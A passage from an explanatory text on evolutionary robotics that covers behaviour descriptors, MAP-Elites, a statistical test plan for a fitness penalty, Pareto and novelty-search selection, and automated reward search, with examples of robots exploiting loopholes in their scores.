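4. It standardises every feature by subtracting the population's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that metres and seconds count equally.
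5. Optionally, it multiplies each feature by a weight, 0.25 + I. Here I is the feature's mutual information with fitness, a measure of how much the feature tells us about the score.

Gomes and colleagues tested the derived descriptors in three simulated tasks with several robots, using a search algorithm that rewards unusual behaviour. The derived descriptors performed about as well as hand-picked ones. In one task, the robots have to escape through a gate that closes soon after the first robot has passed. The descriptor derived for this task covers three groups (the robots still inside, the gate and the walls) and has about 23 numbers, while the hand-picked one had four.

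The optional weights are less suitable for detecting unintended strategies because they emphasise features associated with high fitness. When the fitness score itself is in doubt, the feature that reveals the strategy may be one that the score doesn't measure. A researcher can leave the weights out or calculate them from the task measure instead of fitness.

### Mapping the alternatives with MAP-Elites

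A descriptor can also organise the search itself. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced MAP-Elites, an algorithm that looks for the best controller of every behavioural type instead of the best overall. It works as follows:

1. The researcher chooses a descriptor and divides its range into cells.
2. The program tests some random genomes and puts each in the cell that matches its behaviour.
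3. It picks a genome from the map, mutates it and tests the result.
4. If the new controller's cell is empty, or holds one with lower fitness, the new controller takes the cell. Otherwise the program discards it.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until it runs out of trials.

A controller competes only with others that behave similarly, so a slow but unusual gait survives. In an ordinary run, faster gaits would replace it before researchers saw it.

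*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Mouret and colleagues, 2014) used such a map to help a six-legged robot recover from damage. The researchers built the map in a simulator, and the physical robot then tried a few very different gaits from it. The descriptor was the fraction of time that each foot touched the ground, and fitness was walking speed. One cell was for gaits in which no foot ever touched the ground. The researchers assumed that it would stay empty, since a robot can't walk without its feet.

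MAP-Elites filled the cell, so the researchers knew that an unexpected strategy existed. They identified it by watching the video, in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. Lehman and colleagues note that the program ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the flip did not count against the robot.

Elbow-walking met every condition in the score, but it would matter a great deal to a designer who planned to penalise foot contact, perhaps to reduce wear. A finished map lets the designer forecast the effect of such a penalty without another run. If f(c) is the best fitness in cell c and the new term g depends only on the descriptor, the predicted winner is the cell with the highest

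$$f(c)+w\,g(c)$$

Suppose the fastest ordinary gait moves at 0.3 m/s with each foot on the ground half the time, while the elbow-walker moves at 0.1 m/s without its feet touching the ground. If the penalty is w times the average foot contact, the ordinary gait scores 0.3 − 0.5w and the elbow-walker scores 0.1, so the elbow-walker scores higher when w is above 0.4. This calculation predicts the best behaviour in the map, which may not be the one an ordinary run would find first.

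Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box clumsily. Lehman and colleagues report that the algorithm found ways to hit the box so that the box forced the gripper open and lodged inside, which let the arm carry it to a wide range of positions.

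The main drawback is the amount of computation required. With five levels of contact per foot, six feet give 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, and with ten levels they give a million. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, note that the algorithm needs many evaluations. They propose to reduce the number by using the fact that the best controllers in different cells tend to have genomes from the same small part of the search space, even though they behave differently. Coarser cells also require fewer evaluations, but they group different strategies together. For damage recovery, *Automating damage recovery in a legged robot* (2025) found that map size affects a trade-off between the speed of the recovered gait and the ability to adapt to different leg failures.

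MAP-Elites also cannot detect differences that its descriptor doesn't measure. If the descriptor records only foot contacts, a forward gait and a backward gait may fall in the same cell, and the algorithm then keeps only the faster one.

### A test plan for one new term

Suppose a simulated four-legged robot earns one point per metre walked in a 10-second trial, and the designer wants to subtract 0.1 points per unit of motor effort. The plan below combines several of the methods to test whether this penalty changes the robot's strategy.

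Researchers can evolve controllers with no penalty, with a tenth of the planned penalty and with the full penalty, keeping everything else the same, including the number of trials. The smaller penalty helps to show where any change in strategy begins.

To compare three conditions, researchers can run each one 20 times from different random genomes, for 60 runs in total. They choose one final controller from each run by that run's own fitness function, test it in 100 new trials with varied starting positions, and average the results. The run is the unit of comparison, because treating the 100 trials as independent evidence would make the result look far more certain than it is.

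For every final controller, researchers can record the distance walked, the effort, the score with and without the penalty, and the fraction of time that each foot touched the ground. They can score a hand-written trot in the same way. Before the runs begin, they can write down a rule for what counts as standing still, such as moving less than half a body length with all four feet down at least 95 per cent of the time. Someone who doesn't know which condition each controller came from can then classify the remaining gaits from video.

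Researchers can compare distances with the Mann–Whitney test, as Godin-Dubois and colleagues did. It uses only the ranking of the runs, so it doesn't assume a bell curve. They can compare the number of runs that ended in standing still with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. Two tests for each of two penalties make four, so the Bonferroni correction requires each p-value to be below 0.05/4 = 0.0125 instead of 0.05. This correction can change a conclusion. According to an earlier version of the spider paper, layered networks statistically outperformed pattern generators on speed, but in the later version the difference is not significant after correction.

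Both tests are necessary, as some invented results show.

| | No penalty | Full penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that trot | 18 | 9 |
| Runs that stand still | 2 | 11 |
| Distance of a trotting robot | 4.0 m | 3.8 m |
| Effort of a trotting robot | 20 | 15 |
| Average distance over all runs | 3.6 m | 1.7 m |

No robot walked 1.7 m, the average distance with the penalty, so it is misleading to conclude from the averages that the penalty halved the robots' speed. The Mann–Whitney test is little better, because it barely distinguishes a slightly slower gait from one that vanished in half the runs. A randomly chosen run without the penalty goes farther than a randomly chosen run with it 93 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. That figure would be 90 per cent if all 20 penalised robots had trotted 3.8 m.

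The counts show the change of strategy directly, since 2 of 20 robots stood still in one condition and 11 of 20 did in the other. Fisher's test gives p = 0.006 for this difference, which is below the corrected threshold. Ten runs per condition would probably have been too few, because even a difference of 1 of 10 against 6 of 10 gives p = 0.057.

**Interpretation.** Cross-scoring then shows what kind of change it was.

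| What the penalty did | Foot contacts | Better group without the penalty in the score | Better group with it in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered the score of the same gait | Same | Neither | Neither |
| Slowed the development of the same gait | Similar | Trained without it | Trained without it |
| Made a different strategy the best | Different | Trained without it | Trained with it |
| Trapped the search in a worse strategy | Different | Trained without it | Trained without it |

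In the invented results, a trotting robot that evolved without the penalty scores 4.0 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 when the penalty is applied, while a robot that stands still scores about zero. The penalty therefore trapped 11 runs in the worse strategy of standing still. It worked as the designer intended in the other nine runs, because those robots score 3.8 − 0.1 × 15 = 2.3.

The designer can confirm this with a last set of runs that continue to evolve a finished trotting controller with the full penalty. If its descendants keep trotting and use less effort, the penalty is harmless once a gait exists, and the designer can introduce it late. If they slow down and stop, the penalty's weight is too high at any stage.

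## Selection without a single weighted sum

The test plan can reveal that a weight is too high, but the designer still has to pick it before the first run, without knowing how it will affect the robots' behaviour. Some selection methods avoid this choice by keeping the terms separate. Others ignore the task score during the search and favour robots that behave differently from earlier ones.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

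Multi-objective selection treats each term as an objective of its own and never adds them up. Controller A dominates controller B if A is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The controllers that no other controller dominates make up the Pareto front. Take three controllers for a four-legged robot that should walk far with little effort:

| Controller | Distance | Effort | On the front? |
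|---|---|---|---|
| Fast trot | 4.0 m | 20 | Yes |
| Clumsy trot | 3.5 m | 22 | No |
| Standing still | 0 m | 0 | Yes |

The fast trot dominates the clumsy one because it goes farther with less effort. But no walking robot can dominate one that stands still, because walking always takes some effort. The jointless piles of bricks in the experiment by Rebolledo and colleagues survived for the same reason.

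If the score were distance − *w* × effort, the fast trot would win when *w* is below 0.2 and the idle robot would win when it is above. Pareto selection keeps both, so the designer can choose after seeing what each controller does. The designer can then discard any controller that walks less than 1 m, and a minimum in metres is easier to justify than a weight that converts effort into metres.

A weighted sum can also miss a good compromise. Suppose three controllers score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two objectives. With weights γ and 1 − γ, the third always gets 0.4, while the better of the other two gets at least 0.5. No choice of weights selects the third controller, although neither of the others dominates it. The mediocre robot in the corridor was in this position when it lost on the sum to robots that went nowhere.

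### Pareto selection on three tasks

*Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (Trianni and López-Ibáñez, 2015) compares the two approaches in simulation. The same evolutionary algorithm ran 20 times in each condition, and only the scoring and selection differed. The Pareto version selected controllers by hypervolume, the size of the region of possible scores that they dominate.

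The first task was driving around a looping maze. The ordinary fitness function was Floreano and Mondada's product of speed, straightness and clearance from walls. For Pareto selection, the researchers split it into two objectives, fast straight driving and clearance. They also tried a weighted sum of the two, with five sets of weights.

Runs that selected on the original product reached high values of both objectives more often than the Pareto runs did. But all their best robots drove fast and spun on the spot when they met a wall, always in the same direction. They got trapped in parts of the maze because they could not handle both left and right bends, and each visited less than 20 per cent of it. Pareto selection also produced some robots like these, along with fast robots that ignored walls and others that kept clear of walls but did not navigate. It also often produced robots that followed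 a wall at reduced speed and explored the maze well.

The product favours the spinning robots, as an example with illustrative numbers shows. A wall-follower that scores 0.7 for driving and 0.6 for clearance at every time step averages 0.42. A spinning robot that scores 0.9 on both for 90 per cent of the time, and zero while it turns, averages 0.73.

Neither objective measured exploration, so a robot's place on the Pareto front could not show that the wall-followers were best. The researchers identified them by separately measuring the share of the maze that each robot covered. Pareto selection had only kept wall-following in the population long enough for the researchers to find it, and the weighted sums occasionally did the same. With a weight of 0.2 on driving, evolution got stuck on robots that only kept clear of walls, and with 0.6 or 0.8 it mostly found fast robots that did not avoid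 walls.

In the second task, ten robots had to travel as a flock. The two objectives were how far the centre of the group moved and how close together the robots were at the end. A packed group that never moves scores very well on closeness, and some weighted-sum runs got stuck there even with a weight of 0.8 on movement. Suppose a motionless group scores 0 for movement and 0.9 for closeness, and the first group that moves scores 0.1 and 0.6. Under equal weights the motionless group scores higher, 0.45 to 0.35, but it doesn't dominate the moving group, which has the better movement score. For most combinations of movement and closeness, Pareto selection reached the combination in at least 12 more of its 20 runs than the equally weighted sum did, and every Pareto run produced a reasonably good flock.

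The third task had a severe bootstrap problem. Six robots had to switch off 18 beacons, and a beacon went out only when two robots (three in a harder version) were within 25 cm of it at the same time. The task score was the share of beacons switched off. Some runs of the two-robot version stayed at zero for many generations before they improved, and most runs of the three-robot version never found a good strategy.

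Trianni and López-Ibáñez then added a second objective, the share of beacons that each robot visited. This produced suitable controllers in every run of the harder version and made no substantial difference in the easier one. Robots that tour the beacons without waiting rarely meet at one, so a heavily weighted bonus for visits could have made touring the highest-scoring strategy. Making visits a separate objective kept these robots in the population while still letting the researchers pick the final team by the first objective alone. They did not test a small bonus for visits, so the experiment doesn't show that the separate objective was necessary.

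Not every comparison finds that Pareto selection performs better. In an earlier one by Capi, a robot had to stay near another robot and also collect objects. Pareto selection and the weighted sum did not differ significantly in performance, although the weighted sum took more computation because each set of weights needed its own run.

Pareto selection also weakens as the designer adds objectives. If scores on *m* objectives are random and independent, one controller dominates another with probability 1/2^m. In a population of 100, the Pareto front contains about five controllers on average with two objectives, but at least 90 with ten. The designer then has to choose from nearly the whole population.

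Trianni and López-Ibáñez describe the objection that someone must still choose a controller as a "feeble argument". They argue that the designer chooses from a limited set, can see the trade-offs, and would have to examine several controllers anyway. This is a good answer for the maze, where the researchers could measure exploration, but it helps less when the designer has no measure of the wanted behaviour and can only watch the robots.

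### Novelty search

Novelty search ignores the task score and selects controllers whose behaviour is unusual. The program compares behaviour descriptors and calculates

$$\rho(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

where μ₁ to μ_k are the *k* most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past ones. If *k* is 15, a robot that stands still may score well the first time, but it scores close to zero once 15 others have done the same.

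Gomes, Urbano and Christensen tested this on simulated swarms in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, with 30 runs per method. In one task, seven robots had to gather in a 3 m square arena although they could detect each other only within 25 cm. Selection by fitness used their final distance from the centre of the group. In about 40 per cent of the controllers it produced, the robots stood still or wandered at random, which kept them no farther apart than they had started. Novelty search produced only about 10 per cent of such controllers. The best final scores were still similar, so standing still delayed selection by fitness here but did not usually prevent it from finding better controllers.

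The other task did trap it. Five robots shared a charging station that held one robot at a time. Each started with 1,000 units of energy and used 5 per second at rest or 10 at full speed, in a trial of 250 seconds. The fitness function was

$$F=0.9\times\text{share of robots alive at the end}+0.1\times\text{average energy}$$

with energy as a fraction of a full battery. The researchers added the energy term because robots in the first generation rarely survived to the end, so the survival term alone would seldom distinguish between controllers.

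A robot that never moves lasts 200 seconds and one that drives at full speed lasts 100, so if no robot finds the station, a motionless swarm scores about 0.04 and a fast one about 0.02. The shaping term therefore gives an early advantage to robots that stay still until they die. Of the 30 runs with selection by fitness, ten nearly reached the maximum score and ten never produced a swarm in which even one robot survived reliably. In some of the failed runs, all the robots remained almost static. In others, one robot occupied the station until the end and the rest died.

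Novelty search consistently evolved swarms in which four or five robots survived. Its descriptor contained the number of survivors and the average energy of the living robots, nearly the same two quantities as the fitness function. The designers therefore gave both methods much the same knowledge, but novelty search stopped rewarding a small gain in energy once many swarms had made it.

Designers can also select for diversity as well as the task score. In *Encouraging Behavioral Diversity in Evolutionary Robotics*, Mouret and Doncieux (2012) argue that evolution tends to converge too early when the score rewards only task success, and they favour diversity of behaviour over diversity of genomes. Their study varied the type of network and the measure of diversity. According to Trianni and López-Ibáñez, it found that diversity works best as a separate objective alongside the task score.

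Mouret and Doncieux recommend measuring a controller's diversity as its average distance from the rest of the population. Suppose a population contains only standing and walking robots, the distance between the two behaviours is 1, and a share *p* stands still. In a large population, a standing robot then has a diversity of about 1 − *p* and a walking robot about *p*. If 90 per cent stand, a walking robot's diversity is about 0.9 and a standing robot's about 0.1. Once most robots walk, the standing robots have the higher diversity. Rewarding diversity therefore penalises any common strategy, including the one the designer wants, so the designer still has to use the task score to make the final choice.

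### The choice of descriptor

Novelty search doesn't need a formula for good behaviour, but it does need a way to measure how much behaviours differ. Critics can reasonably object that this brings back the designer's assumptions, and the charging experiment supports them. When the researchers added speed and distance from the station to the descriptor, novelty search did significantly worse. Speed and distance were easier to vary than the number of survivors, so it explored many combinations of them in which at most one robot survived.

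Leaving speed out of the descriptor also had a drawback, because it made one successful strategy less common. Robots using this strategy charged, moved a short way off and waited there, almost motionless, to save energy. The smaller descriptor could not distinguish this strategy from similar ones with more driving.

Gomes and colleagues found two ways to improve the search that used the larger descriptor. One gave a novelty score only to controllers above a minimum fitness that rose during the run. The other scored each controller as 75 per cent novelty and 25 per cent fitness, another weighted sum, with the weight chosen by trying three values. When they later derived descriptors from a formal description of the task, they also added a fitness objective, because novelty search can perform poorly in very large behaviour spaces.

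Other researchers have tried to make the choice of behavior measure matter less. *Behavioral diversity measures for Evolutionary Robotics* explores measures that use only a robot's sensor and motor values, and *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics* (2013) studies generic measures for swarms. Such measures require less knowledge of the task, but they create large behavior spaces that are only weakly related to it. *Behavioral Diversity with Multiple Behavioral Distances* proposes using several measures, either averaged or switched at random during the run. The problem also affects MAP-Elites. *MAP-Elites Enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* uses only two features, the numbers of movable and non-movable modules in a robot's body, and warns that the choice of features may affect the search considerably.

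Some scores need no description of the task at all, but they have loopholes of their own. Delarboulas, Schoenauer and Sebag (2010), in *Open-Ended Evolutionary Robotics*, scored a robot's "curiosity" by grouping its sensor and motor readings into states and calculating

$$-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

where p_i is the share of time it spent in state *i*. A robot that never moves has one state and scores zero. But the researchers point out that a robot can score well by dancing in front of a wall. One that cycles evenly through eight states there gets 2.08 (using natural logarithms). An explorer that spends 90 per cent of its time with nothing in sight and the rest spread evenly over 20 other states gets only 0.62.

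The curious robots stayed close to the walls in a maze, because open areas always produced the same readings. In the easier of two mazes, the 100 best curious robots visited 13 per cent of the floor at least ten times, compared with 21 per cent for novelty search using the robot's final position as its descriptor. Across all the robots that evolved, the figures were 55 per cent for curiosity and 49 per cent for novelty search. The researchers ran each method only 11 times.

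*Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (2024) rewards swarms for predicting their own sensor readings. It reports that this produces a variety of behaviours and is competitive with novelty search when both use the same genetic algorithm. The score could favour swarms that stay still, because readings that never change are the easiest to predict.

### Objectives for the network

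Helper objectives can also reward the controller's structure instead of its behaviour. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen, 2019) tests three such objectives in Pareto selection alongside the task score. The first rewards networks that divide into modules in a way the researchers recommended. The second rewards any strong division into modules, and the third rewards networks that divide differently from the rest of the population.

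They ran each version 50 times on two tasks. One was to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel "retina" whose left and right halves could be processed separately. The other was to make a simulated six-legged robot walk as far as possible in 400 time steps.

| Task | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Retina with separate halves | The recommended division and diversity reached perfect scores fastest |
| Retina without separate halves | Diversity helped, while the other two did worse than the task score alone |
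| Six-legged robot | Diversity did significantly better than every other version |

For the robot, the researchers had recommended one module for each type of joint movement. The best network matched this recommendation exactly in 42 per cent of the runs that rewarded it, yet these runs performed only about as well as those that rewarded modularity in general.

A modular but useless network can be on the Pareto front, just like an idle robot. Clune and colleagues had earlier found that strong pressure on structure could produce networks that performed badly. When Ellefsen and colleagues applied the general modularity objective in only a quarter of selections, it did better on the retina problem, though still not as well as the other two.

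Structural diversity did about as well as behavioural diversity on the walking robot and reached good solutions faster on the retina task, and using it doesn't require anyone to describe the robot's behaviour. But the researchers measured modules at the inputs for one task and at the outputs for the other, so they still had to judge where the relevant structure would appear.

These results also bear on the claim that Wankelmut requires methods that favour modular networks. Variety in how networks divide into modules may help more than modularity itself, but this has not been tested on Wankelmut. An algorithm can also be biased towards robots with more complex bodies, as *Phenotypic complexity and evolvability in evolving robots* describes. With two evolution strategies, this bias produced robots that had more springs and outperformed those from the standard algorithm.

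### How much to tell evolution

Researchers disagree about how much of the solution a designer should write into the score. A sparse task score leaves evolution free to find a strategy nobody thought of, while a detailed score helps overcome the bootstrap problem.

The maze experiment supports prescribing less behavior in the fitness function. Its function rewarded fast, straight driving away from walls, but the robots that explored best followed walls slowly. Selecting swarms by how close together their robots were likewise missed those that gather by first following walls, because wall-following initially moves the robots farther apart. Floreano and Urzelai's lamp-seeking Khepera shows that a sparse score can be enough.

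The beacon results support the opposite case. When three robots had to meet, most runs selected on the task score alone failed, and runs with four would presumably have done worse. Divband Soorati and Hamann's comparison of fitness functions also supports it.

The charging station experiment offers support to both sides. Its designers considered the energy term necessary, but that term rewarded robots for sitting still. They estimated that about 1 per cent of random controllers kept at least one robot alive in at least one of ten trials. At that rate, a first generation of 200 would contain at least one such controller about 87 per cent of the time. Selection for survival alone might therefore have been enough to start many of the runs, although this depends on how the program combined the ten trials.

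A designer can avoid part of the conflict by using knowledge to guide the search but not to define success. *Beyond black-box optimization* divides process helpers into task-specific ones, which require knowledge of how to solve the task, and task-agnostic ones, which do not. The objective for visiting beacons is task-specific, and behavioural diversity is largely task-agnostic. The evidence favours trying both before writing a more detailed fitness function, because the designer can ignore them when choosing the final controller.

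Trianni and López-Ibáñez accept that ordinary selection is more powerful when the designer already has a good fitness function, since it doesn't spread the search over a whole Pareto front. They add that much past research "concealed the laborious process of finding the right fitness function". If so, published successes with detailed fitness functions understate how much work those functions took to design.

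### Searching for the reward

The designer can also automate the choice of reward. An outer search proposes a reward, an inner search trains controllers on it, and the outer search keeps or changes the reward based on how well the trained controllers score on a task measure. For example, if the task measure were distance walked, the outer search would reject a bonus for staying upright that was large enough for a motionless robot to earn more reward than a walking one.

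This moves the problem to the outer measure used to compare rewards. A search that measured only distance might have kept the reward that led to the PyBullet humanoid's impossible jump. The search would also take a lot of computation. Pagliuca and colleagues used ten runs of 50 million time steps per reward, so testing 100 rewards on one robot in the same way would take 50 billion time steps.

Narrower searches carry less risk. One such search evolves only the potential function in potential-based shaping, which leaves a reinforcement learner's optimal policy unchanged. Trianni and López-Ibáñez describe another, by Doncieux, that collected useful pieces of behaviour on a simple version of a task and then rewarded controllers for using them on the full version. That reward was a separate objective, so a misleading piece of behaviour could not outweigh the task score.

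Language models can now propose reward functions, mostly for reinforcement learning. These can contain loopholes. Claude's humanoid reward, for example, gave the robot points for standing still. Logging the metres walked would reveal a robot that exploited such a loophole, provided that distance is measured independently of the reward. If the same model writes both the reward and the test of success, one mistake about the task can affect both.

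A reward that passes the test may also suit only the learner used in the search, since PPO and OpenAI-ES produced different results under the same rewards. A designer who evolves controllers with a reward that a language model wrote for a reinforcement learning project should therefore expect to repeat the search.
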